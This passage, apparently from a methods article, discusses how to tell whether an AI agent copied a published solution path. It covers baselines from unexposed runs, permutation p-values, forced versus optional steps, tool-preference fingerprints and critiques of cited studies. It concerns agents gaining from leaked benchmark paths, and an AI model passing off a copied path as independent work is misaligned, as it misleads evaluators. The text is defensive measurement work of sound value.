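One scheduling task is to book a 30-minute design review with Bob at a given time, which takes a single call. An ambiguous one is to help prepare for tomorrow's meetings, and the agent has to decide what that involves. On the ambiguous requests, similarity between Llama's runs fell to 0.54, while the other models stayed above 0.80. A single threshold for all tasks and models would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others. With only three or four tasks in each category, the smaller differences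 in the table may be due to chance.

When two runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that someone monitoring an agent could check only those two calls. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls, so the runs had few later steps at which to diverge.

The final messages to the user matched exactly in under 5% of pairs, even when the tool sequences were identical. Identical wording is therefore much rarer than identical actions between runs of one model, so a long passage repeated word for word is stronger evidence than matching actions that two runs were not independent.

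These figures come from short tasks, simulated tools, one system prompt and models that are now old. Real tools can return different results from one day to the next, which would probably make runs less alike. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of similarity for any single task. When Yagubyan split the runs into halves and computed the similarity within each half, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.66.

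### Newer models and longer tasks

Yagubyan compared these results with an earlier study of agents that answer questions by searching, which found 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences in ten runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) has since revised that study with newer models. Four models answered each of 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. The questions require facts from more than one article, and the models could search, retrieve an article or submit an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct sequences in ten runs, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. The newer models were therefore about as repetitive as Yagubyan's.

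Llama's independent runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. An early match with a published path is therefore weaker evidence when the run comes from Claude or GPT-5 than when it comes from Llama.

Coding tasks leave more room for runs to differ. Mehta also ran each of the four models five times on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench's software repair tasks, with a command line as the only tool. Claude averaged 53.3 steps and Llama 27.9. The standard deviation in step count was 17.7% of the mean for Claude and 68.9% for Llama.

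The edit distance between two traces is at least the difference in their lengths, so their normalised similarity can't exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. Two Llama runs one standard deviation apart, with about 18 and 37 steps, could reach at most 0.49. Two Claude runs with about 49 and 58 steps could reach 0.84. If the analyst codes only tool names, every step in this harness has the same code, and the similarity equals the length ratio whatever the agents did.

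*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found similar variation. It ran each of 27 coding tasks ten times on a tidier version of the code and ten times on a messier one. Runs with the same prompt and code differed widely in the number of tokens they used and even more in the number of files they read. This variation should make a copied path easier to detect on such tasks than in a three-call office job, provided the step labels distinguish one command from another.

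### Success and shared mistakes

Runs tend to agree more on tasks that the agent gets right. In Yagubyan's study, combinations of model and task with a similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Mehta found success rates of 82% to 87% on questions where a model used at most two distinct sequences, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks and found that agreement between repeated runs often predicted success better than the model's token probabilities or its own assessment.

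Much of this connection comes from easy tasks, where agents both agree and succeed. Mehta found a weaker connection after controlling for difficulty, and none for Claude. Failed runs can still lack steps that every successful run needs, so if the published path and the suspect run both succeeded, the fairer comparison is with independent runs that also succeeded.

A shared mistake isn't proof of copying either. On 10% of Mehta's questions, Claude used at most two distinct sequences in ten runs and most often gave an answer that the scoring counted as wrong. Some of those answers were correct and only worded differently from the answer key, but many were real errors that the model kept repeating. A mistake shared by a published path and a later run is strong evidence of copying only if independent runs of the later agent seldom make it.

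Developers also have a reason to make runs more alike. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the same normalised edit distance between repeated runs as one of twelve measures of reliability, and count higher similarity as better. They found only small improvements in reliability across 15 models. If developers make agents more consistent, baseline similarity will rise, and a close match will be weaker evidence than it is now.

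### Temperature

At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most probable next token, so two runs of the same task should be identical. Mehta tested this with 20 questions and five runs at each setting. The table shows the average number of distinct action sequences in five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
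| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

At temperature 0, Claude and Gemini each took the same path on almost every run. If one of these paths had been published, a later run by the same model would have matched it exactly without seeing it. GPT-5 and Llama still varied between runs.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, examined the variation among 60,000 coding runs by three models in two harnesses. With DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token has the highest probability, and every later token depends on the one chosen.

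In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens about a repair to the web framework Django. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Differences in wording don't always lead to different tool calls.

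The temperature recorded in a log may not have been fully applied. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini initially produced identical action sequences in over 99% of Mehta's runs. The service did not fully apply the setting until Mehta also set top_p, a parameter that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. An investigator should therefore check that the baseline runs vary as much as the agent's ordinary runs do.

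Temperature has a less clear effect on the similarity between different models. When Yang and colleagues lowered Kimi-K2's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, its tool-use similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.81 to 0.86. But repeated measurements at 0.3 had a standard deviation of about 0.05, as large as the rise. For DeepSeek-V3, the score varied between 0.65 and 0.69 with no consistent trend.

### Convergence through shared training

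Agents can also choose the same design because their training has made it the obvious one. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) gave ten software design tasks to teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents, with 20 independent teams per task. Vigraham listed the main design decisions for each task, and a language model checked which of them each team had discussed.

One task was to build a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a user can send. Teams with no outside material discussed only 3.3% of the listed decisions, or about 4 out of a possible 120 across the 20 teams. They went straight to the standard "token bucket", in which each request uses a token and the bucket refills at a steady rate, although other designs exist, such as counting requests in a moving time window. If a published write-up recommended a token bucket and a later agent built one, the match would be almost no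 evidence that the agent had read the write-up.

Familiar problems don't always have this effect. Teams that designed an LRU cache, which discards whatever has gone unused for longest, discussed 54% of the listed decisions. Vigraham attributes the difference to training data that contains one dominant answer for rate limiters and several for caches. That fits the results, but the study did not examine the training data. It also measured which decisions the teams discussed, not how similar their finished designs were, and used the same model to design and to evaluate.

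Instructions can also narrow the choice. Teams given an open-ended request for a task scheduler discussed 27.5% of the decisions, compared with 10.5% for teams given a code skeleton to extend. An investigator who shortens or rewords the original prompt for baseline runs may therefore get the wrong baseline.

Shared training also affects agents that run different models. Yang and colleagues' tool-use score averages how closely two models match in their choice of optional tools, their habits between neighbouring calls, and their reuse of results. Two Claude models scored 87.2% and two DeepSeek models 86.7%. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from different developers, still scored 81.1%, about six points lower. The comparison covers only these three pairs.

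Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 of Claude's transcripts. Its graph edit similarity to Claude rose from 0.42 to 0.65, but its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, whose transcripts it wasn't trained on, rose almost as much, from 0.39 to 0.59. Most of the increase probably came from learning how to do the tasks, which made the model more like any competent agent. On the tool-use score, which excludes tools that every successful model called, only its similarity to Claude rose.

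### The harness

Changing the harness can make two models look far more alike. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 τ-bench tasks, first in a simple harness that alternates reasoning and tool calls, then in OpenHands, which adds instructions such as to combine several actions and use efficient tools. The models' agreement on optional tools rose from 0.21 to 0.76, their similarity in habits between neighbouring calls from 0.76 to 0.89, and their similarity in reusing results from 0.99 to 1.00.

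Yang and colleagues call this test preliminary, and 14 tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect is very large. If GPT-5 had run in OpenHands and matched Claude's optional tools 76% of the time, an investigator using the 21% baseline from the simpler harness might conclude that GPT-5 had read Claude's transcripts.

### Testing a suspect run against unexposed runs

All these influences affect unexposed runs too, so an investigator can allow for them without measuring each one separately. The procedure is to collect n runs under the same conditions as the suspect run but with the published path hidden. The investigator scores each of these runs against the published path, and then scores the suspect run in the same way. If k of the n unexposed runs score at least as high as the suspect run, then

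p = (1 + k) / (1 + n).

If the suspect agent never saw the path, its run is one more run of the same kind, and each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to rank first. The chance that the suspect run ranks among the top k + 1 is then (k + 1) / (n + 1), or less if there are ties. The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect run itself and keeps p above 0, since a finite number of runs can't show that a score is impossible without copying.

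With n independent runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1). Ten runs can't give a p-value below 0.09, even if the suspect run is more extreme than all of them, so Yagubyan's ten runs per task would be too few for the conventional threshold of 0.05. Reaching that threshold takes at least 19 runs, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

Every unexposed run needs to be scored against the published path, because the similarity of unexposed runs to each other is a different quantity. If the published path contains a strange detour, independent runs may score 0.90 against each other but only 0.50 against the path. A suspect run that scores 0.80 against the path would then look unremarkable compared with 0.90, although it is far above 0.50.

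In the invented shop, run A's agent had read R, and the run's edit similarity to R was 0.83. Suppose the investigator collects 19 unexposed runs of the same model, of which seven match R perfectly, four score 0.83 and eight score less. Then k is 11 and p is 12/20, or 0.60. A's score is not unusual by this test even though its agent had read R, so a high p does not show that an agent worked independently. A more detailed comparison, such as one that includes arguments or wording, might give a different result.

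More runs won't make p small if perfect matches are common. If 30% of unexposed runs match the published path perfectly, p for a suspect run that also matches it perfectly will settle around 0.30, however large n becomes. More runs do make p more precise. Suppose one unexposed run in ten would score as high as the suspect run. With 19 baseline runs, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of them does, which gives a p of 0.05. With 99 runs, the chance of a p that low falls to about 2.5%.

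The result is valid only if access to the path is the only difference between the baseline runs and the suspect run. This is difficult to ensure when a provider hosts the model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each combination of three coding harnesses and two models 52 times on the same machine-learning task. They fixed the harness versions and model names, but the companies hosting the models could still change the software, load or routing at any time. Baseline runs made months after the suspect run may therefore come from a different system under the same name. Running open-weight models on the investigator's own machines avoids most of this problem.

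Their results are also a reason to avoid very small baselines. When they compared the quality of the finished work from three runs of each combination, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Vigraham's baselines also varied, even with 20 teams each. When Vigraham repeated the open-ended LRU cache task, the share of decisions that teams discussed fell from 54% to 44%.

As in the BrowseComp runs, blocking individual addresses may not be enough to hide the path. If some baseline agents find it, their scores will probably rise, and the test will be more likely to miss copying. An investigator should search the baseline transcripts for signs that an agent saw the path and exclude any run in which one did.

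### Comparing one run with many published paths

A popular benchmark task may have 50 public transcripts. If an investigator compares a suspect run with all of them and reports only the best match, a low p is likely by chance. With 50 independent comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/50 = 0.001, which takes at least 999 baseline runs to reach.

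A correction that needs fewer runs treats the search for the best match as part of the test. The investigator compares every run, suspect and unexposed alike, with all 50 paths, keeps each run's highest score, and applies the formula for p to those scores. The unexposed runs have had the same 50 chances to match a path, so 19 of them are again enough to reach 0.05.

This method can miss a suspicious match with an unusual path if another of the 50 paths is so ordinary that nearly every run matches it perfectly, because nearly every run then has a highest score of 1.00. The investigator can correct for this by subtracting each path's average score across all 20 runs before taking each run's highest score. A perfect match with the ordinary path then counts for almost nothing, while a score of 0.80 against a path that averages 0.40 counts for 0.40. The average has to include the suspect run so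 that all 20 runs are treated the same way.

### From a flagged run to a probability of copying

The probability that the agent worked independently depends partly on how common copying is, so even a valid p-value is not that probability. Suppose an investigator screens 1,000 runs, of which 3% copied a published path. The detector flags 90% of the runs that copied and 20% of those that did not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
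|---|---|---|---|
| copied | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| did not copy | 194 | 776 | 970 |
| total | 221 | 779 | 1,000 |

Of the 221 flagged runs, 27 had copied, so the probability that a flagged run had copied is 12%. The rates behind this figure are assumptions, but not extreme ones. A fixed threshold of 0.85 could easily flag a fifth or more of independent runs on tasks like Yagubyan's, where many independent runs are identical.

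The same calculation in odds shows what would have to change:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of copied runs flagged / share of other runs flagged).

Before a flag, the odds that a run was copied are 3 to 97. A flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, to about 0.14, a probability of 12%. To make copying more likely than not, a flag would have to multiply the odds by more than 97/3, or about 32. A detector that still caught 90% of copied runs could then flag no more than 2.8% of uncopied runs. The test against unexposed runs can provide such a threshold, but only with at least 35 baseline runs for each suspect run. A stricter threshold will usually miss more copied runs too, which raises the number of baseline runs needed.

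Other evidence can raise the odds before anyone computes a similarity score. If a log shows that the agent opened the published path, the investigator might start from even odds that the agent followed it. The same flag, with the same error rates, would then raise that probability from 50% to 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

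## Separating forced steps from free choices

Comparing a suspect run with unexposed runs shows how unusual its similarity to a published path is, but not which steps produced the similarity. Some steps match because the task allows no alternative. Only steps that an agent could have skipped, reordered or replaced can be evidence of copying, so it helps to separate these free choices from forced steps before scoring.

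### How much a matching order can prove

Suppose an agent has to look up a flight, a hotel and a rental car before it books a trip. If no lookup needs another's result, the agent can do them in any of 3! = 6 orders. If independent agents use all six equally often, one in six will match the order of a published path by chance. If the hotel lookup needs the arrival time from the flight lookup, only three orders remain, and one agent in three will match. If the car lookup also needs the hotel's address, only one order is possible, and every successful agent will match.

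The number of valid orders therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. When k orders are equally likely, an unexposed agent matches the path with probability 1/k, so a match multiplies the odds of copying by at most k. With six orders and the 3% rate of copying from the screening example, a match would raise the probability of copying from 3% to about 16%. If only half of the agents that follow a path keep its order and the rest choose at random, the probability of a match among them is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12, and the factor falls from 6 to 3.5.

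An agent can have free choices besides the order of its steps. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system that builds training environments for tool-using agents, allows for parameters that can differ between equally valid runs, such as a limit on the number of search results. *TIER* (2026), a reward scheme for training such agents, gives full marks to any valid sequence of steps that ends in the right answer, regardless of its length or which of several equivalent tools it uses. Both ignore these differences to avoid penalizing a good agent for an unusual route, whereas an investigator of copying wants to measure them.

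### Mapping the valid paths

Most tasks mix forced steps with free choices, which makes the valid paths hard to count by hand. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes each task as a finite automaton, a map of states connected by tool calls. A call may move the task forward or leave the state unchanged, as a harmless extra lookup does. If the map has no entry for a call in the current state, the evaluator records the call as harmful. A "golden" path reaches the goal using only calls that move the task forward.

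CORE grades an agent by removing the calls that left the state unchanged, then comparing the rest with every golden path using the Li–Liu version of edit distance. The agent's grade is its best score across these comparisons, so it isn't penalized for taking an unusual but valid route. This is an improvement on comparing every run with a single reference.

The same map can show how forced a task is. Let N(q) be the number of ways to reach the goal from state q by calls that make progress. N is 1 at the goal, and everywhere else

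N(q) = Σ N(q′),

where the sum has one term for each such call and q′ is the state it leads to. For the trip with three independent lookups, the agent has three possible calls at first, then two, then one, so N is 6 at the start. One of the examples in CORE is a farm rover that has to water a plant. Its golden path is to unlock the safety catch, move, scan, open the valve, water the plant and log the result. If this is the only golden path, N is 1, and two rovers that make no extra calls will produce identical traces.

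Michelakis and colleagues built 14 simulated worlds with about ten tasks each and checked every automaton by hand. In some worlds, such as those for simple calculations and database updates, many sequences of steps reach the same end state. In the robotics and compliance worlds, preconditions fix much of the order, so the same similarity score should count for less there.

Their results also show that a step can be "forced" because the rules require it or because the result depends on it. In the compliance world, every run passed a check of its final state, but the average path score was only 0.41. In one task, the rules required the agent to check whether a policy was part of the terms of service before enforcing it. The agent enforced the policy without checking, and the final state was still right. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, uses a narrower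 definition that would cover only steps the result depends on. It marks certain calls as critical, usually the final ones that carry out what the user asked for, and ignores the order of everything else. In the invented shop, only the exchange would be critical. For an investigation of copying, the behavior of unexposed agents matters more. If many of them skip a required check, an agent that performs it has made a choice.

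CORE's method of removing calls would also discard unnecessary calls, which are the ones most worth comparing. After finding the customer by email, the agent in run R looked up the same customer by name and zip code. CORE would probably treat the second lookup as leaving the state unchanged and remove it, along with the calculation in run A.

Coding tasks usually leave more freedom than the shop does. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that repaired the same fault, one in 10 steps and the other in 49. The difference in length alone limits their normalised edit similarity to 0.20. Across 2,500 coding runs, the choice of files did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, while the choice of functions within those files distinguished them better. Editing the same file is therefore weak evidence that one agent copied another. Editing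 the same function is also weak evidence when both agents succeed, since the repair may have to go there, although they have more freedom in how they reach it.

A task's success rate is a poor guide to how much freedom an agent has in solving it, because an easy task may have one obvious solution or dozens. *TopoCurate* (2026), which describes a method for selecting training runs, found that tasks with similar success rates can differ considerably in how many distinct families of solutions they have.

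### Forced and optional tools

Few tasks come with a hand-checked automaton. Yang and colleagues instead infer the forced steps from the runs themselves, as part of their tool-use score, Action Graph Similarity. For each task t, they collect the models that succeeded and list the tools each one called. The forced tools are those in every list:

forced(t) = ∩ Tools(M, t),

where M runs over the successful models. The optional tools are those that at least one successful model called and at least one did not. Two models agree on an optional tool if both call it or both skip it. Their agreement on the task is

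(optional tools on which they agree) / (all optional tools),

and the first part of Action Graph Similarity is the average over all tasks that have at least one optional tool.

In the invented shop, runs R, A, B and D all called the name-and-zip lookup, the order lookup, the product lookup and the exchange. If these four runs are the whole pool, those tools are forced and three others are optional.

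| Optional tool | R | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| email lookup | called | called | skipped | called |
| user details | skipped | skipped | called | skipped |
| calculation | skipped | called | skipped | skipped |
| **agreement with R** | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Counting all seven tools would give 6/7 for A and 5/7 for B, a difference of 14 percentage points. The difference is 33 points on the optional tools alone. Filtering out the forced tools removes the part of B's similarity that came from the task. But D still agrees with R completely, because the filter doesn't remove habits that come from a shared model.

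The classification, and therefore the score for R and A, depends on which runs are in the pool. The shop's rules require the agent to identify the customer by email or by name and zip code, so neither lookup is forced. The method still labels the name-and-zip lookup as forced because all four agents happened to use it. If a fifth successful agent used only the email lookup, the name-and-zip lookup would become optional, and A would agree with R on 3 of 4 optional tools instead of 2 of 3. If the pool contained only R, A and D, the email lookup would count as forced, the calculation would be the only optional tool, and A would agree with R on 0 of 1.

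The method also counts it as agreement when both agents skip an optional tool. B's only agreement with R is that neither used the calculator. Counting only optional tools that at least one of the two agents called would give 1/2 for A, 0/2 for B and 1/1 for D. In a large pool, one model's odd call can make a tool optional, and every pair of models that skipped it then gains a point of agreement.

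To test how much the pool matters, Yang and colleagues removed two models at random and recalculated the scores of eight others, repeating this 100 times. The ranking remained stable, but the average scores were 1.4 to 2.1 points lower than with the full pool, as one would expect if rare tools inflate agreement. Removing two of 18 models is a mild test, though, and most investigations would have far fewer models.

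### Habits of sequence and dependence

The other two parts of Action Graph Similarity describe how an agent connects its calls. The sequence part uses three rates:

- the share of writes (calls that change the database) that a read immediately follows, as when an agent checks its own change;
- the share of writes that immediately follow a read;
- the share of errors after which the agent calls the same tool again.

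These rates form a vector for each run, and the score for a task is the cosine between the two runs' vectors. The score is 1 if both vectors are all zeros and 0 if only one is.

The dependency part also takes a cosine between vectors of three numbers, this time from the arrows that show which call used an earlier result:

- the share of calls after the first that used an earlier result;
- the length of the longest chain of arrows;
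- among the results that later calls used, the share that fed two or more of them.

Human annotators agreed with the language model on 96% of a sample of 50 arrows it had accepted as real. This sample can't show how many real dependencies the model missed.

Action Graph Similarity is the unweighted average of the three parts. Here it is for the shop, using the data arrows from the earlier graph comparison. The retry rate counts as 0 because none of the runs had an error.

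| Runs compared | Optional tools | Sequence | Dependency | Action Graph Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| R and B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| R and D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B scores higher than A on the full measure, but A scores higher when only the optional tools are counted. The ranking reverses because A makes a single calculator call between the product lookup and the exchange. In R and B, the exchange comes straight after the lookup, so each run has a sequence vector of (0, 1, 0). The benchmark treats the calculator as neither a read nor a write, so A's vector is (0, 0, 0) and its score falls to 0. Averaging over many tasks would reduce the effect of such accidents, but an investigator usually has one suspect run on one task.

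The dependency scores hardly differ because the length of the longest chain dominates the cosine. The other two components are shares, which can't exceed 1, while the chain can have any length. R's vector is (0.5, 2, 0.5). Doubling its longest chain would give (0.5, 4, 0.5), and the cosine between the two vectors would still be 0.99. Two competent agents will therefore tend to score close to 1 on this part, even if they otherwise behave differently.

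### Eighteen models on customer-service tasks

Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight developers with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted 150 customer-service tasks, 50 each for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Action Graph Similarity ranged from 71.5% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 to 84.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off. Kimi-K2 with thinking scored 82.7%, the highest of any model not made by Anthropic and close to Claude Opus 4.1's 83.0%. On optional tools, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more often than Opus 4.1 did, at 82.6% against 81.0%, while Kimi-K2 without thinking agreed only 70.2% of the time.

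In a separate test of three models from other developers, counting the forced tools as well raised agreement with Claude by an average of 12.2 points.

| Model | Optional tools only | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Opus was more similar to Claude Sonnet than Gemini 3 Pro was, by 5.0 points without the filter and 20.8 points with it. Yang and colleagues conclude from Opus's unchanged score that its similarity comes from optional choices. But the unchanged score is hard to explain, since including forced tools that both models called should raise any score below 100%. Failed runs in which Opus skipped forced tools could have cancelled out the increase.

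The study also separated tasks by outcome for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi-K2 with thinking and GPT-5.

| Outcome | Pair | Optional tools | Sequence | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both succeeded | Kimi-K2 and Claude | 0.661 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| both succeeded | GPT-5 and Claude | 0.196 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| both succeeded | Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 | 0.143 | 0.912 | 0.882 |
| both failed | Kimi-K2 and Claude | 0.355 | 0.829 | 0.953 |
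| both failed | GPT-5 and Claude | 0.258 | 0.680 | 0.899 |
| both failed | Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 | 0.387 | 0.583 | 0.888 |

When both models succeeded, the sequence scores were between 0.89 and 0.91 for every pair, so they didn't distinguish the pairs. Successful agents probably had little choice about when to look something up and when to change it. When both failed, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, and Kimi-K2 and Claude were clearly the most alike. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared ways of handling errors. An agent that has left the correct path has more ways to continue, so a matching series of failures can be more informative than a matching success. Matching failures can also reflect a model's habits, like the mistakes Claude repeated in Mehta's experiments.

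The optional-tool scores in this table look more decisive than they are. When both models succeeded, the pair of Kimi-K2 and Claude scored more than three times as high as the pair of GPT-5 and Claude. For each outcome, the scores of the three pairs add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the pool consisted of only these three models. In such a pool, an optional tool always divides the models two against one, so exactly one pair agrees on it. A high score for one pair therefore means low scores for the others, and three models that chose at random would average 1/3. GPT-5's agreement with Claude was 0.196 here but 71.3% in the main comparison, which used a larger pool. The tasks also differed, but changing the pool can change the score a lot by itself.

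When both models failed, the closest pair on optional tools was Kimi-K2 and GPT-5, at 0.387. Yang and colleagues describe the similarity between Kimi-K2 and Claude as stable across outcomes, but for optional tools it depended on whether the models succeeded.

To check whether the benchmark's demands alone had made all the models similar, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison for eight models with GPT-5 as the reference. All eight were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, by 1.0 to 8.6 points. They take the 5.8-point difference for Kimi-K2 with thinking as a sign that it inherited behaviour from Claude. But the difference was larger for DeepSeek-R1, at 7.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 were also closer to Claude. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 behaves differently from most other models.

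The six-point gap between model families is weaker evidence still, because it rests on only one pair of models from different developers. The scores were also lower in the test with two references, which used the same 50 tasks. The Claude pair scored 82.1% instead of 87.2%, and the DeepSeek-R1 and Claude pair scored 77.9% instead of 81.1%. Different runs or settings might explain this, but shifts of 3 to 5 points are almost as large as the gap between families.

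### A student with a known teacher

Comparing commercial models can't establish why they are alike, because outsiders don't know what data their developers used. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-14B model on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from the airline and shop tasks, so its teacher is known. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the training, serves as the control.

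| Measure | Similarity to Claude | Change | Similarity to DeepSeek-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.58 → 0.41 | −0.17 |
| sequence | 0.50 → 0.58 | +0.08 | 0.63 → 0.49 | −0.14 |
| dependency | 0.73 → 0.99 | +0.27 | 0.71 → 0.87 | +0.16 |
| Action Graph Similarity | 0.59 → 0.72 | +0.13 | 0.64 → 0.59 | −0.05 |
| graph edit similarity | 0.42 → 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.39 → 0.59 | +0.20 |
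| Response Pattern Similarity (1 to 5) | 2.03 → 3.39 | +1.36 | 2.00 → 2.81 | +0.81 |

Graph edit similarity, which keeps the forced steps, barely distinguished the teacher from the control. Response Pattern Similarity, the model judge's score for the agents' messages, has the same problem to a lesser degree, since similarity to the control rose more than half as much as similarity to Claude.

Action Graph Similarity clearly separated the teacher, Claude, from the control, DeepSeek-R1, but some of its components separated them more than others. The student's dependency score rose towards both models, as expected, because it depends mainly on long chains of calls, which a weak model has to learn before it can do the tasks at all. On optional tools, the student's agreement with Claude rose by only 0.05 and its agreement with DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.17, so most of the separation came from the student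 moving away from the control. Overall similarity to the teacher rose by 0.13, which is clearly larger than the variation between repeated measurements of Kimi-K2, but the 0.05 fall in overall similarity to the control might be noise.

A second known pair comes from coding. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared agents by how often they used each of a set of recurring procedures. One agent ran SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' frequencies p and q,

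JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how varied an agent's procedures are. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents share no procedure. It was 0.25 between student and teacher. Models from the same family but different generations had a divergence of 0.52, and one model in two harnesses had 0.53.

This result supports the Qwen experiment's finding that training on another model's transcripts passes on habits of action. But it again comes from only one student and one teacher, and Oderinwale did not remove forced steps. The comparison of harnesses may also overstate their effect because it included Agentless, which takes every task through a fixed procedure.

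### What the shared model still explains

Once the forced steps are gone, the remaining choices best reveal which model is acting. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offered models several tools that did the same job, such as calendar tools from different providers. They shuffled the order of the tools and kept their descriptions similar in length, so that the task gave no reason to prefer one. For each of 36 open-weight models, they recorded 50 choices in each of 20 situations. A statistical test distinguished all 630 pairs of models and never mistook two samples from one model for samples from different models. For seven of the eight model families with more than one member, distances to other families were 1.8 to 3.0 times the distances within the family.

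The preferences did not depend on familiar brand names. In a test of 12 models, replacing the tools' names with random strings left every verdict unchanged. The preferences also did not depend much on instructions, since adding a hidden system prompt changed the verdict in only 1 of 15 cases.

Identifying a model this way takes many choices. With only five choices in each of five situations, Wang and colleagues' test distinguished 37% of the pairs. A single run may contain only a few free choices, as R did, and many unrelated models could make the same ones.

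Coding agents show similar habits. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that tested whether an agent checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the specification contradicts the tests. From these decisions, the method identified the correct model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness, but it needed separate reference data for each harness. When the test included unknown models from the same families, the method distinguished known models from unknown ones with about 80% accuracy, so it can still confuse closely related models.

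Unrelated models also share some preferences, which makes 1/k too low an estimate of chance agreement. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models requests that any of five tools could answer. They measured bias as the share of choices δ that would have to move to another tool for all five to be equally common. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, δ averaged 0.37. As with step codes, the chance that two independent choices agree is the sum of the squared probabilities p_i of the five tools:

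Σ p_i² = 1/5 + Σ (p_i − 1/5)².

With five tools, the last sum is at least 5δ²/6, so two independent choices by Claude would agree at least 31% of the time on average, versus 20% with no preference. Five of the seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, tended to favour the same tools. The models also preferred tools near the top of the list, so two agents that read the same list in the same order are more likely to agree, even if they are otherwise unconnected.

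An investigator can allow for such habits by weighting each free choice by how often unexposed runs of the same model make it. Suppose these runs make choice i with probability p_i, the choices are independent, and an agent that follows the path always copies them. A complete match then multiplies the odds of copying by

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

Suppose that unexposed runs of D's model include the email lookup 90% of the time, skip the user details 80% of the time and skip the calculator 90% of the time. If these choices are independent, D's perfect agreement with R would multiply the odds by only 1/0.648, or about 1.5. A single shared call that unexposed runs rarely make would be much stronger evidence. Real choices are seldom independent, since an agent that double-checks one thing often double-checks others, so multiplying their probabilities usually exaggerates the evidence. Counting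 how many unexposed runs make the whole combination of choices is safer.

Action Graph Similarity does not include such weights because it is meant to detect the influence of training. Yang and colleagues want to find habits that a student shares with its teacher, such as an unnecessary lookup, but these habits produce false matches when the question is whether an agent read a particular page. The measure also compares optional tools only by name, so it can't distinguish a copied search query from an original one.

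## Tests in which it is known what the agent had read

Even a match on every optional choice can't prove copying. In the invented shop example, run D's trace would be the same whether or not its agent had read R. To find out which agents had seen the path, an investigator needs either a log of what they read or an experiment that controls what they read.

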